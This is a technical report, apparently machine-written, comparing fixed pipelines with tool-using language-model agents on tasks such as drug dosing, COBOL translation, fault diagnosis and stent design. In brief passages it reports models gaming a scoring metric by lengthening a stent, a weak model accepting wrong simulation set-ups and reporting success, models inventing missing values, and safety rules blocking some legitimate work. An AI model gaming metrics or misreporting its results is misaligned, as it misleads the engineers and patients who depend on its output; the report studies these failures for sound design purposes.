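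The mechanism also applies to language models. A tool call changes what the model reads next, and how much harm a mistake does depends on whether anyone can undo it. Tests that start from clean, correct histories can therefore overestimate how well an agent will do on its own.

The formulas carry over less well. They compare the learner with an expert at every step, whereas a tool-using task may have several good routes and no agreed expert. They also require each state to contain everything relevant to the next decision. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, notes that agents depend on stored history and retrieved evidence, so flawed intermediate results feed into later decisions. A theorist can define the state as the entire history, but then almost no state occurs twice and ε is very hard to estimate. Training also differs, because developers now train many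 models partly by rewarding success. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the reasoning models ignored earlier mistakes.

### Multi-step actions in reinforcement learning

Macro-tools also have a precedent in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) define an "option" as a course of action with a set of states in which it can start, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a condition for ending. For example, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its rule is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open.

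"Write order" has the same parts. It can start only if the case record contains a dose. Its code then determines the actions, and it ends once it has notified the pharmacist. An option can also react to events while it runs, so it is broader than a fixed sequence of actions.

A perfect decision-maker with every primitive action available can do at least as well as one restricted to a set of options. Macro-tools are therefore useful only if the decision-maker is imperfect or if the tools save time or computing.

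A restricted set of options can also make a goal unreachable. Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four rooms, with eight options that each led from a room to one of its doorways. When the goal was a doorway, planning with these options found the best route from every cell after two rounds of calculation, while planning with single steps had covered only the cells nearest the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, planning with the doorway options alone could never fully solve the task, because they all ended at doorways. Adding single steps solved the problem and kept much of the speed.

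Sutton and colleagues also showed that leaving an option early can shorten a route. In another task, seven options each led to a landmark. The best route that ran each chosen option to completion took 600 steps. Switching whenever a different option looked better cut this to 474, while the best route using primitive actions took 425. They proved that switching in this way never does worse on average than completing each option, provided the planner has valued the alternatives correctly.

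That proviso is a problem for language models, which have only a rough judgement of which tool is better. If a model could stop "prepare dose" between the calculation and the limit check, it could again skip the check. Coded stopping conditions, such as a missing laboratory result, give some of the flexibility without that risk. The planning results also assume that the planner can accurately predict where each option will end and what it will cost, but a language model usually has to rely on a written description of the tool.

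### A few decisions can carry most of the harm

The calculations so far give every failure equal weight. Suppose instead that an error in five of the agent's six choices can only delay an order, with a harm score of 1, while an error in the sixth makes the dose wrong, with a harm score of 1,000. With a 2% error rate per choice, the expected harm per order is 5 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 20.1. Fixing the five minor choices reduces it to 20.0, while fixing only the dose choice reduces it to 0.1. Fixing one choice can therefore make a design far safer than fixing the other five.

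One free field can have the same effect. If the model could type the dose, the pipeline would still have a single tool sequence. The 400 mg limit would block any larger dose but allow 225 whole-milligram doses above the correct 175 mg.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous quantities, such as a force or a flow rate, a learner's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task in the worst case. A model that resets an infusion pump every few minutes might compound its errors in this way, but one that enters a single dose does not.

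*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that help run computer networks, takes consequences into account when defining levels of autonomy. Each level specifies which tools can read information, which can change something, and which checks the system cannot bypass. The survey also separates permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. An agent with 30 read-only tools may therefore have less authority than one with a single tool that changes a router's settings. What an agent is allowed to change is a better guide to risk than how many tools it has, though misleading information from a read-only tool can still lead a person to make a harmful change.

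Developers may not know in advance which mistakes are serious. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner that cannot copy an expert everywhere, and so must make some mistakes, has to interact with its environment to find out which ones are particularly serious. For medical software, this suggests using simulated patients and a hazard analysis before choosing which decisions to fix.

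### Errors move to the decisions that remain

Even when a developer fixes the order of the steps, the model may still choose the wrong tool, supply the wrong arguments or misread the result. Albayaydh and colleagues found all three errors in the papers they reviewed. When a user left out a required value, models tended to invent a plausible one instead of asking. Errors also occurred in special tool-calling modes. In one category of a widely used benchmark, models in these modes made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 for models that wrote their calls as ordinary text.

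A macro-tool can also make an error harder to notice. If the agent with primitive tools uses the wrong patient in one of its calls, the error may show up as a weight that doesn't match the note. When the model gives "prepare dose" the wrong patient, the tool takes every value from that patient's record, so the order is internally consistent even though it is for the wrong patient.

*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) provides some evidence on where errors occur. It compared ways of turning questions about a program into queries for Joern, a tool that searches source code. In one version, the model wrote the query. In another, the model filled in a structured form with a small set of permitted query types and fields, and code built the query from the form. Four models each ran 20 tasks three times, with up to three attempts whenever an error could be corrected. The percentages below are calculated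 from the published rates of completed runs and correct results.

| Model | Model writes the query: correct / wrong / no result | Model fills in a form: correct / wrong / no result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 43% / 55% / 2% | 58% / 42% / 0% |
| Llama 70B | 30% / 70% / 0% | 55% / 45% / 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 32% / 68% / 0% | 35% / 30% / 35% |
| Llama 8B | 30% / 70% / 0% | 35% / 18% / 47% |

For the two small models, the form hardly improved the share of correct results, but it cut the share of wrong results by more than half because many attempts failed visibly when the model could not fill in the form properly. This improves safety if someone is available to deal with the failures, since software can detect an invalid form much more easily than a plausible wrong answer.

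The two large models always produced a valid form, but more than 40% of their results were wrong, and a validator that checks only the format would have accepted all of them. Narasimhan also tested an agent that chose among five tools. On the three models with usable data, this agent made more errors than the version in which the model wrote the whole query, even though one tool call has a far smaller action space than free text.

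The experiment used only 20 tasks and models that are old and small by current standards, so its percentages are unlikely to apply to a newer system, but the distinction between wrong results and visible failures is still useful.

### Defects in fixed code repeat

When a decision is fixed, a programmer also has to make it in advance and may get it wrong. Suppose a hospital processes 3,000 orders a year for patients who need the reduced protocol. If a programmer types 5 mg per kilogram instead of 2.5 in that protocol, all 3,000 orders will be for twice the intended dose, unless the 400 mg limit lowers it or someone notices the mistake. A model that picks the wrong protocol 2% of the time would get about 60 of those orders wrong.

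The coded defect is easier to find than a random model error, because one test with a patient who needs the reduced protocol would expose it. One correction would then fix it everywhere. If the model makes an error at random in 2% of such cases, a tester who tries 50 of these patients has a 36% chance of never seeing it. Model errors can also repeat, because every copy of the software may use the same model and misread the same unusual abbreviation.

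The average failure rate does not show this difference. Suppose the pipeline has a 5% chance of containing an undetected defect that spoils one order in five. This possibility raises the expected failure rate by about one percentage point, roughly as much as misreading the weight does. Yet 19 out of 20 such pipelines would have no such defect, while the other would spoil a fifth of its orders.

Defects in workflow code are common enough that researchers build tools to find them. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) collected 861 issue reports from 13 open-source frameworks for building workflows and agents, and used them to characterise bugs and test a program that checks workflows before they run. According to the paper, some frameworks already check whether components fit together, but these checks catch only basic structural errors. The share of workflows with defects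 cannot be determined from issue reports, which show only that problems occur.

*λ_A* (2026), which presents a formal language for describing agents, gives examples of how the fixed parts can fail. A loop may give the model no action for finishing, so it always runs until it reaches the maximum number of steps. If that maximum is set to zero, the loop never does any work. The paper's checker can detect both mistakes from the configuration without calling a model. It could not detect a wrong dose per kilogram, because the code would still be valid, so only a test or a reviewer who knows the protocol would catch that error.

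### Cases that the designers did not foresee

A fixed design can handle only the cases that its code covers. *λ_A* gives the example of a router that sends each input to one of several procedures but has no default, so an input outside the listed categories causes an error. In Narasimhan's experiment, the program that turned forms into queries covered every task in the test, but a programmer would have had to extend it to handle anything beyond the form's fields. The reported success rates therefore don't show how the design would handle unexpected requests.

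The disadvantage of fixing decisions depends on how often unforeseen cases arise and how good the alternative is. Suppose the pipeline fails in every unforeseen case, while the agent handles 70% of them correctly. On ordinary cases, the pipeline fails 1.0% of the time and the agent 12.3%, as in the original drug-order example. The agent then has the lower overall failure rate only if more than about 14% of cases are unforeseen. If the model's error rate per choice falls from 2% to 0.1%, this threshold drops to about 0.8%. A better model can therefore weaken the case for a fixed pipeline, even if the pipeline works as well as before.

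How the pipeline fails matters as much as how often it fails. If it detects that the note mentions a recent weight loss and passes the case to a pharmacist, it causes a delay, but if it uses the old weight without any warning, it may cause an overdose. Recognising an unfamiliar case is difficult, and a developer has to assign that decision either to code, which can test only for known warning signs, or to a model, which may miss them.

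Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose stopping an agent when a specific requirement for its next action is missing. The system then asks the user, makes one limited check or hands the case to a person. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, enforcing these rules while the agent ran blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions. Usability on authorised tasks was 75–92%, so the rules also prevented some legitimate work.

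## Fixed pipelines with a language model inside the steps

A fixed pipeline repeats a short cycle. Code selects the next step, the model produces output in a defined format if the step requires it, and code checks the result. The run then continues or stops at a named step, so an engineer knows where to look.

### One run, from alert to draft ticket

*Blueprint First, Model Second*, by engineers at Alibaba, describes a pipeline that diagnoses Java programs that have run out of memory. After an alert, code finds the affected server and checks that it has stopped receiving users' requests, because the next step freezes the program while copying its memory to a file. If the server is still in use, the run stops. Otherwise, code copies the memory, searches the copy and the logs in parallel, compares the findings and looks up similar past cases. The model only explains the cause and suggests a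 fix. An engineer reviews the draft ticket before anyone acts on it.

In one incident, the copy showed that a store of session records had grown to 1.8 GB. The model traced this to a setting that had fallen to zero after a database change, so the program never deleted old records. The draft was ready in about five minutes, whereas engineers took about 30 minutes on average to do the diagnosis by hand.

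Code also checks the format of the model's answers. For example, it can require a list of the three objects that use the most memory, but the model decides how to identify them, and a format check can't verify that they are the right three.

About six incidents a quarter involved copying the memory of a server that was still handling requests, and there were none after the developers added the check on whether a server was in use. A second pipeline, which sorts crash reports from an Android app, cut false-positive tickets from about 30% to 8%. The developers attribute this to two checks. If code cannot match a crash to a source file, it sends the case to a person instead of letting the model guess which team is responsible. If code finds no change that might have caused the crash, it does not issue a draft. The figures for both pipelines come from normal operation rather than a controlled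 experiment.

The developers also removed individual checks in controlled runs. With one check removed, the Java pipeline passed empty data to the model, which reported a nonexistent memory leak as the explanation. Without the check for a suspect change, the Android pipeline identified a nonexistent file as the cause. The steps still ran in the right order both times, so the fixed order alone did not prevent these errors, and the pipelines depended on checks that someone had thought to write.

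### Rules in code and rules in a prompt

The same developers tested their approach on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark. Each plan has to meet the user's explicit requirements, such as a budget, and common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. With Claude Sonnet 4 in every system, the pipeline met all these constraints in 35.6% of tasks, compared with 18.0% for a multi-agent system that Google designed for this kind of planning and 10.4% for an ordinary agent.

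For example, the pipeline uses code to prevent repeated restaurants. The code keeps a list of the restaurants already in the plan and offers the model only the others. The pipeline never repeated a restaurant, while the ordinary agent did so 156 times and Google's system 20 times, although both were instructed not to.

However, the pipeline violated more of the users' explicit requirements than Google's system did, 336 against 265. The pipeline's developers had concentrated on the common-sense rules and had not written checks for everything a user might specify.

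The developers tested whether the pipeline did better only because it contained more knowledge of the rules. They wrote all of its rules into the other systems' prompts and ran 100 tasks. The best of those systems scored 24.5 and the pipeline scored 37.2, which suggests that enforcing rules in code improves performance more than stating them in a prompt.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. About 54% of the pipeline's plans met every common-sense rule, so more than 450 of the 1,000 plans must have broken at least one, yet the breakdown lists only 11 violations. The paper also defines the score in the 100-task test as the average share of constraints met, which would give the pipeline's main results a score of about 71, not 37. The finding about restaurants is easier to trust because the model cannot pick an option that code has already removed.

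### The COBOL experiment

Most comparisons of pipelines and agents change several things at once, such as the prompts, the tools and the amount of tuning. Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, changed only whether deterministic code or the language model controls the run. Their system translates programs from COBOL, an old language still common in banking and government, into Python. Both versions used the same models, prompts, settings and source programs, and the same six tools for reading, writing and listing files, fetching web pages, running commands and managing versions of the code.

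In the fixed version, code set the order of the stages, the checks and the retries. In the other, the model chose the tools and their order, how to repair failures and when to stop. The programs came from a standard COBOL test suite and averaged about 1,200 lines, and each has tests with known outcomes. Lwin and Kumar translated every program several times.

They used four measures. Accuracy is the share of a program's tests on which the translation gives the same output as the original. The success rate is the share of runs in which the translation runs without errors and passes every test. The other two describe each program's worst runs, and are the 5th percentile of accuracy and the average accuracy of the worst tenth of runs.

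| Model | Control | Mean accuracy | Success rate | 5th percentile | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 0.964 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Code | 0.969 | 0.910 | 0.962 | 0.956 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Model | 0.964 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Code | 0.961 | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
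| Grok Code Fast 1 | Model | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.934 |

With all three models, fixed control had slightly higher mean accuracy and better results in its worst runs, while model control had a higher success rate. These results are compatible because accuracy, unlike the success rate, gives credit for a partly correct translation.

Suppose a program has 100 tests and each version translates it ten times. The fixed version passes every test in eight runs and 90 tests in the other two, so its success rate is 80% and its mean accuracy is 98%. The model-controlled version passes every test in nine runs but only 60 in the tenth. Its success rate is higher, at 90%, but its mean accuracy is lower, at 96%.

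The published averages also imply that runs under model control failed less often than runs under fixed control, but passed a smaller share of their tests when they did fail. A successful run has an accuracy of 1, so the mean accuracy and the success rate determine the average accuracy of the failed runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed runs passed about 65% of their tests under fixed control and 56% under model control. For GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the figures are about 66% and 43%.

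The figures also suggest that most of the lost accuracy came from programs that failed on nearly every run. About one run in ten failed, often badly, yet the 5th percentile for a typical program was less than 0.02 below its mean. If failures had been spread randomly across programs, that gap would have been much larger. Rerunning a failed translation would therefore rarely fix it.

The clearest difference was in cost. Model control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens as fixed control. On programs that read and write files in sequence, a successful translation cost more than $140 under model control and about $40 under fixed control.

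The implications for a safety case depend on what happens to a failed translation. If a single failed test blocks release, a failure wastes time and money but does no direct harm. The success rate, which is higher under model control, then matters more than the accuracy of the failed runs. If a partly correct translation can go into use, the severity of failures matters too.

Even then, the share of failed tests is a poor measure of danger. A translation that passes every test but rounds interest payments wrongly in an untested case is much harder to catch than one that fails half its tests. Fixed control's better results in the worst runs are therefore weak evidence that it is safer.

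Fixed control guarantees that the tests run every time, whereas a model that decides when to stop may skip them. A developer could get the same assurance by running the tests separately on the agent's output. Either way, the safety case depends on the quality of the tests. Lwin and Kumar add that this kind of work suits a pipeline unusually well because it has clear stages and automatic checks, so the result may not hold for more exploratory tasks.

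### How far the advantage extends

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed workflows with agents on 19 sets of tasks, using the same model and tools. The workflows scored 0.64 on average and cost less than half as much as the agents, which scored 0.56. On a medical-records benchmark, the workflows scored 0.87 and the agents 0.69. But the agents did better on seven of the 19 sets, including customer service for a shop and several short reasoning puzzles.

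This comparison is less even than the COBOL one because the researchers spent about six weeks writing and refining the workflows, while the agents worked from a default prompt. When the researchers tuned a single prompt for each task, one model call without tools averaged 0.56, the same as the agents. Some of the workflows' lead may therefore come from human knowledge of the task, which a pipeline is a good way to store.

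*LLM-as-Code* argues on principle that programs should control the run. Its example is a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. A model in charge of the loop might fetch one page twice, miss another or stop early, whereas a loop in ordinary code runs exactly eight times. The paper says that a stronger model would make these mistakes less often but could still make them.

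An agent usually rereads the whole history of the run at every step. In the paper's proposed design, each model call instead receives the details of the calls that led to it and a short summary of any finished branches. The length of the prompt then depends on how deeply the calls are nested, not on how many steps have already run.

The developers tested the design on tasks done by operating a computer through its screen. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 93.5% of the browser tasks, 80.0% of the tasks using several applications and 100% of the operating system tasks. The same model run as an ordinary agent scored 78.5%, 60.2% and 91.7%, with a limit of 100 steps compared with 15 for the design. The paper reports an overall score of 86.8%, against 80.4% for the best rival, but the 86.8% covers only these three groups of tasks, and the rivals' overall scores apparently cover more. The agents'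 scores come from a public leaderboard, so differences in prompts and tools may explain part of the gap.

*LLM-as-Code* limits its claim to work with a known structure and accepts that open-ended research may suit an agent better.

### Software repair

Software repair is a useful test because people have applied both pipelines and agents to it for years. Agentless, from 2024, showed that a pipeline could compete with the agents of its day. It finds the relevant code, writes several possible repairs, tests them and selects one. The model also writes a script to reproduce the reported bug, and the pipeline keeps the script only if it fails on the unrepaired code, though it may fail for a reason unrelated to that bug.

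Later evidence is less clear. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) examined 80 systems on two public rankings for software repair and found that no single architecture consistently performed best. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey since updated to cover papers up to May 2026, reports that agents now hold the highest scores. For instance, agents built on Claude Fable 5 resolve 80.3% of the issues on SWE-Bench Pro, a hard benchmark.

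But the highest-scoring agents also use the newest and strongest models, so their scores do not show which design is better. When Jiang and colleagues compared only systems that used the same model and were tested on the same benchmark, pipelines performed about as well as agents at a lower and more predictable cost. For example, Agentless resolved more issues than the agent-based system MASAI at roughly a third of the cost. Jiang and colleagues recommend pipelines for tight budgets or weaker models, and agents when a frontier model is available and the highest success rate justifies the expense.

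Some recent systems combine fixed pipelines with agents. The basic version of *VulnResolver* (2026), a pipeline in the style of Agentless, repaired 48.8% of the security flaws it was tested on, compared with 37.5% for a well-known agent using the same model. Adding two agents that can search the code more freely raised the figure to 75.0%, still at a lower cost than the well-known agent. *XFlow* (2026) added a coded procedure to a minimal agent, which raised its score on another benchmark from 77.4% to 79.8%.

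### Turning agent runs into pipelines

An agent can help work out the steps of a pipeline. In *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026), agents at Microsoft investigate faults in a cloud network, and the system gradually turns solutions that keep working into fixed procedures. It classifies procedures into three types.

| Type | How it runs | Rated determinism | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
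| Agent-led | Agent investigates within limits, and a person approves changes | About 50% | 10,000–50,000 |
| Hybrid | Fixed steps, with a model only to interpret, classify or summarise | About 90% | 1,000–5,000 |
| Deterministic | Code without a model | 100% | None |

The paper's term "hybrid" refers to what this report calls a fixed pipeline with model steps. The percentages are ratings, which the paper also uses as reproducibility figures without describing a measurement method.

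When an agent resolves a new fault, software extracts the tool calls, the conditions that led to each branch and the points that need human approval. It replaces details such as device names with variables. The procedure can become a pipeline after at least ten successful runs without a safety violation, if at least 90% of the runs took the same sequence of actions. Removing the model altogether requires at least 50 more successful runs, 99% consistency in the model's classifications, a full set of tests and a human review of the code.

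These thresholds are modest for safety-critical work. If runs are independent, a procedure that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten runs in a row, and one that fails one time in 20 has an 8% chance of passing 50. The tests and the human review therefore matter more than the number of successful runs.

Over eight months, deterministic procedures grew from none to about 45% of runs, while roughly 30% were hybrid and 25% agent-led by the end. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents about doubled. Malik argues that each step towards fixed code preserves or improves safety, because the resulting procedure is easier to reproduce and engineers can check it before it runs. This is a good argument that fixed code is easier to verify, but it doesn't show that the procedure is right.

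Kumar and colleagues also had models write workflows from records of earlier runs. They told the models to let the generated programs return no answer in uncertain cases, which triggers a call to the original model. They considered a wrong answer worse than no answer because the rest of the workflow cannot recover from it. On three sets of tasks, the programs solved the problems with text patterns and search instead of the intended tools. Most of these programs also worked on new cases, but some were hundreds of steps long, which would make them hard to review.

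### Writing the program once

A model can also write a pipeline without an agent exploring the task first. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model works from a specification of a business process and writes short functions to fit into templates that people have already tested. The program must pass four checks before use, covering security flaws, syntax and types, trial runs, and accuracy against known answers. If it fails, the model tries again with the error messages.

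On 400 requests that required choosing the right software function and filling in its arguments, 384 programs passed. The other 16 ran without errors but gave wrong results, and would have failed silently if the accuracy check had not stopped them. The check works only where someone has supplied the right answers, so a program that passes may still go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Writing a program took about 9,600 tokens and running it took none, so after about 17 uses it had taken fewer tokens in total than calling the model directly each time.

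*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) uses a similar method to keep the data itself away from the model. It argues that once people have validated the code, any remaining error is a programming error that they can find and fix. However, they will find such an error only if something prompts them to look for it.

Trooskens and colleagues give the example of a program that decides whether an insurer will cover a drug used for diabetes and obesity. A model reads the patient's chart and extracts four facts: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood-sugar value, the body-mass index (BMI) and whether earlier treatment failed. Code approves anyone with diabetes, and anyone with a BMI of at least 30 whose earlier treatment failed. It denies everyone else and records each decision.

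In the example, the specification requires a check that the BMI lies between 10 and 100, but the generated program checks only the blood-sugar value. The extraction step may check the BMI, but the example omits its code. If the extraction step does not check it, a misread value of 300 would count as "at least 30", and the record would show a valid rule applied to an impossible number.

### What a system loses without the model

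Code without a model extracts data poorly from varied text. Trooskens and colleagues tested this on 5,680 scanned invoices from hundreds of companies. Fixed text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly, and only about one in ten customer names. A version that kept the fixed sequence but called a model to read the fields extracted 80.0% correctly, the same share as when the model handled the whole task. This task needed a model to read the text, but not to control the steps.

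A system without a model also adapts poorly to change. In the Microsoft network, a firmware update changed the output of a command, and a deterministic procedure could no longer read it. After this failure, the system automatically returned to the hybrid version, in which a model could interpret the new format. It made the procedure deterministic again after a series of clean runs.

This worked because the procedure failed visibly. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the old code might have read the wrong one without raising an error. Malik's system moves a procedure back when it fails, breaks a safety rule or does worse on its tests, but a plausible wrong number might not trigger any of these conditions. A model might have noticed that the column headings had changed, but this isn't guaranteed.

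A pipeline with a model inside its steps can still fail on unforeseen cases. *Blueprint First, Model Second* reports that such a pipeline completed 56.7% of tasks in simulated science experiments, compared with 43.3% for an agent. Both failed on several kinds of task, such as plant genetics, where the solution depended on discoveries made along the way. The pipeline completed 97.0% of household tasks, which followed a few standard patterns. Fixing the steps in advance helps more when a task closely follows a known procedure.

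### Early mistakes that pass every check

A pipeline passes each result to the next step, and later steps usually treat it as true. The Chinese customs system described earlier shortens its list of possible tariff headings twice before choosing one. If either cut removes the right heading, no later step can restore it. On a benchmark of 632 products, the right four-digit heading ranked in the system's top three for 91.5% of products and first for 75.0%. The full six-digit code was right for 64.2%. Zhang and colleagues found signs that some of the benchmark's answers are wrong, so the true error rates may be lower.

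Jiang and colleagues note that in software repair, too, a pipeline that narrows its search in stages cannot return to a file it has ruled out. An agent can go back, but it may also keep searching without settling on an answer.

Strict formats between steps catch some early mistakes. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that estimates the probability that part of a structure will fail. One model turns an engineer's description into a list of uncertain quantities and a formula for failure. Another picks a type of calculation, and a third writes code that calls an established solver. The models never produce the probability themselves. If the solver fails, the final step reports the failure instead of interpreting a missing result.

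The format rules can detect a missing quantity or a badly formed formula, but not a wrong value in the right format. One of the paper's examples is a steel column whose load averages 1,000 kilonewtons with a standard deviation of 200. If the model recorded 20 instead of 200, the solver would run normally and report a precise probability of failure that was far too low. The pipeline pauses to ask for missing information and to let the user confirm the type of calculation, but a non-expert user may not spot the wrong number.

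A developer can add range checks, compare a value with a second source or ask a person to confirm the most dangerous fields. Each check covers a mistake that somebody anticipated, and none of them helps if both sources contain the same error.

### Upkeep

Pipelines are often short. The two fault-diagnosis programs in *Blueprint First, Model Second* have 332 and 290 lines, and one that handles requests for leave has 87. The developers wrote 53 workflows with help from a model, and more than 90% passed their basic checks within five rounds of revision. The rest usually had problems in the specification, such as business rules that contradicted each other. Someone had to resolve those contradictions before the rules could be coded. An agent would have started work anyway and resolved them itself, perhaps differently each time.

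The rules also change after the pipeline is in use. China usually revises its tariff every year and issues further notices in between, so the customs system has to rebuild the affected parts of its index. A hospital would need to do the same whenever a dosing protocol changed, and nothing in the pipeline would show that a protocol was out of date.

Generated code can be harder to maintain. In tests by Trooskens and colleagues, generated programs scored 23.8 on a standard measure that counts the independent paths through code, compared with 8 for code that people wrote. More paths mean more cases to test after every change. Trooskens and colleagues also warn that a new version of the model may require fresh validation, and that the values a model extracts can drift over time while still fitting the required format. A team may therefore have to retest the whole pipeline when its supplier updates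 the model, even if the team's own code hasn't changed.

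## Agents that choose their own steps

A fixed pipeline stops or carries on with bad values when data arrives in a form nobody planned for. An agent can inspect the data and work out how to handle it, which is the main reason to let a model choose the steps. But nobody can then review the steps before the run begins.

### A run at a jet-engine supplier

GKN Aerospace makes structural parts for jet engines. An engine manufacturer sends it the forces that act on a part, and GKN's engineers turn them into input files for a strength simulation. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) gave this job to an agent in a realistic test case. The new delivery of force data differed from the previous one in four ways. The data came in a new file format and in imperial instead of metric units. The points where the forces act had new names, with "left" and "right" replacing "port" and "starboard".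 The manufacturer had also told GKN to multiply one component of every force by 1.04.

A script written for the old data would stop at the new format, and the new names would make the simulation fail later. The other two changes are more dangerous because they would raise no error. If the script read pounds of force as newtons, for example, every force would be less than a quarter of its true size.

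The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code. It found all four changes while reading the files and proposed a seven-step plan, which the engineer approved.

| Stage | What the agent decided | What people had settled |
|---|---|---|
| Read the task | Which files and documents to open, and in what order | The task description and the company's written procedure |
| Plan | The steps, and how to deal with each change | The engineer had to approve the plan |
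| Prepare the data | How to convert formats, units and names, in a script it wrote | The input format of the company's load-processing tool |
| Process the loads | Which functions of the tool to call, and with what arguments | The calculations inside the tool |
| Finish | Which outputs to inspect, and when to stop | The engineer inspected the script and the files |

The company's tool processed the loads, but the agent's script handled the units and the correction factor. A mistake in the script would have fed wrong forces into a tool that worked correctly.

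The researchers ran the agent ten times on the same task. A language model judged whether each script handled all four changes, and a company expert reviewed those judgements. Code then compared the final loads with a reference result that an expert had checked. All ten runs passed. By the paper's statistical method, ten passes out of ten give 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 74%. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take 299 passes in a row.

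The study did not compare the agent with a script, and a developer who expected the units to change could have coded a check for them. The agent's advantage is in handling changes that nobody expected, though here the task description did mention the correction factor. The agent also depended on good documents, and the developers had to add steps that experienced engineers knew from practice but the company's procedure left out.

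### Fallbacks for failed tools

Hospital scans vary in similar ways. Choi, Bae and Na (2026) tested an agent on PET/CT scans of 170 patients with lung cancer in *End-to-End PET/CT Interpretation and Quantification with an LLM-Orchestrated AI Agent*. PET scans show where the body takes up a radioactive sugar, which tumours tend to absorb, and CT scans show the anatomy. The raw files hold several series of images, whose names and settings differ between scanners.

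The agent used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to choose the image series and decide which tools to call. Existing programs aligned the images, measured the uptake and outlined tumours and organs, while coded rules checked for missing outputs and impossible values. Gemini interpreted the images for the draft report. If the program that outlines tumours failed or found nothing, the agent could use Gemini's interpretation instead. Much of this flexibility was planned, since prompt templates guided the main steps. A developer could code the same fallback into a pipeline.

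Choi and colleagues report in their abstract that the agent completed all 170 examinations without help, but they mention one failure in the results section. They compared the agent's findings with the doctors' original reports.

| Finding | Found, among patients who had it | Ruled out, among patients who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Primary lung tumour | 170 of 170 | No such patients |
| Spread to lymph nodes | 84 of 99 | 28 of 71 |
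| Distant spread | 33 of 47 | 80 of 123 |

Every patient had a primary tumour, so an agent that always reported one would also have scored 100%. The agent was right about distant spread for 66.5% of patients, but answering "no spread" every time would have been right for 72.4%. The agent found two of the 11 cases of spread to the adrenal glands and none of the three cases of spread to the brain.

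These errors probably come more from interpreting the images than from choosing the steps, so a pipeline with the same image model might make many of them too. Choi and colleagues conclude that the system should assist doctors, not replace them. A fallback also carries a safety risk, because it produces a readable report where a simpler system would have stopped. The report therefore needs to state clearly that a tool failed.

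### Finding a design that nobody specified

An agent can also reach a solution that its developers did not have in mind. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to redesign a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. Expanding the stent strains the bends in its struts, and magnesium tolerates less strain than the metals in permanent stents. The model could set about 1,650 values describing the shape and run up to 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design.

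The model chose the shapes, how many designs to submit each round (up to three), how to analyse the results and when to stop. It had no control over the simulation or the scoring. Fixed code built each design, simulated it and checked it against limits on inner diameter, shortening during expansion and the amount of metal.

In the first round, the agent tried three ideas. Longer struts cut the strain score by 15% but left the stent too narrow inside. Widening the tips of the bends while shortening the struts made the strain worse. Reshaping the edges of every bend cut the score by 24%, and the agent developed this idea until the score was 32% below the original. The model calls cost $19. Tosca, an established program that adjusts a shape in small steps, cut the score by 10% with the same number of simulations, though Starostina and colleagues accept that an expert might have configured it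 better. On a smaller problem with four values, the language models did not reliably beat a standard optimisation program.

To find out whether the agent used the simulation results, the researchers replayed part of the run with the results shuffled between bends. The agent then made 18 predictions of which bends had the highest strain. Fourteen named a bend in the top five of the shuffled data, and only one named a bend in the top five of the real simulation. The agent was therefore using its observations, so plausible but false data would mislead it.

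The gain was more than ten times the change in score that the researchers measured when they rebuilt the same design. They also tested an earlier design by the agent, which scored about 25% better than the original, in a more detailed simulation that included crimping the stent onto its balloon. Strain was 14% lower and damage at the worst point was 63% lower. But a larger share of the metal passed the threshold for damage (8.6%, compared with 7.0%), crimping took about 16% more force, and neighbouring bends touched when fully crimped. The agent's score measured none of these. The researchers did not run the detailed simulation on the final design, which had the 32% improvement.

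In early trials, a model that knew the part was a stent made it longer in two of three answers. A longer stent shortens by a smaller percentage but is no better, so the researchers changed the scoring rules to limit shortening in millimetres. In another test, six models had to write their own simulation set-up for a bar whose best design was already known. Five of them usually produced a working study, but the weakest accepted set-ups that measured the wrong thing and then reported success. Starostina and colleagues therefore left the set-up to people.

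### Wrong turns on the way to an answer

A bad stent design wasted two hours of the agent's computing time but had no other effect. In many other tasks, an agent's mistake ends up in the answer. Narasimhan's experiment on program queries, which compared writing a query with filling in a form, also tested an agent.

| Design | What the model decides | Correct results with Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
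| Direct | The full text of the query | 43.3% |
| Structured form | One of five query types, and the values of a few fields | 58.3% |
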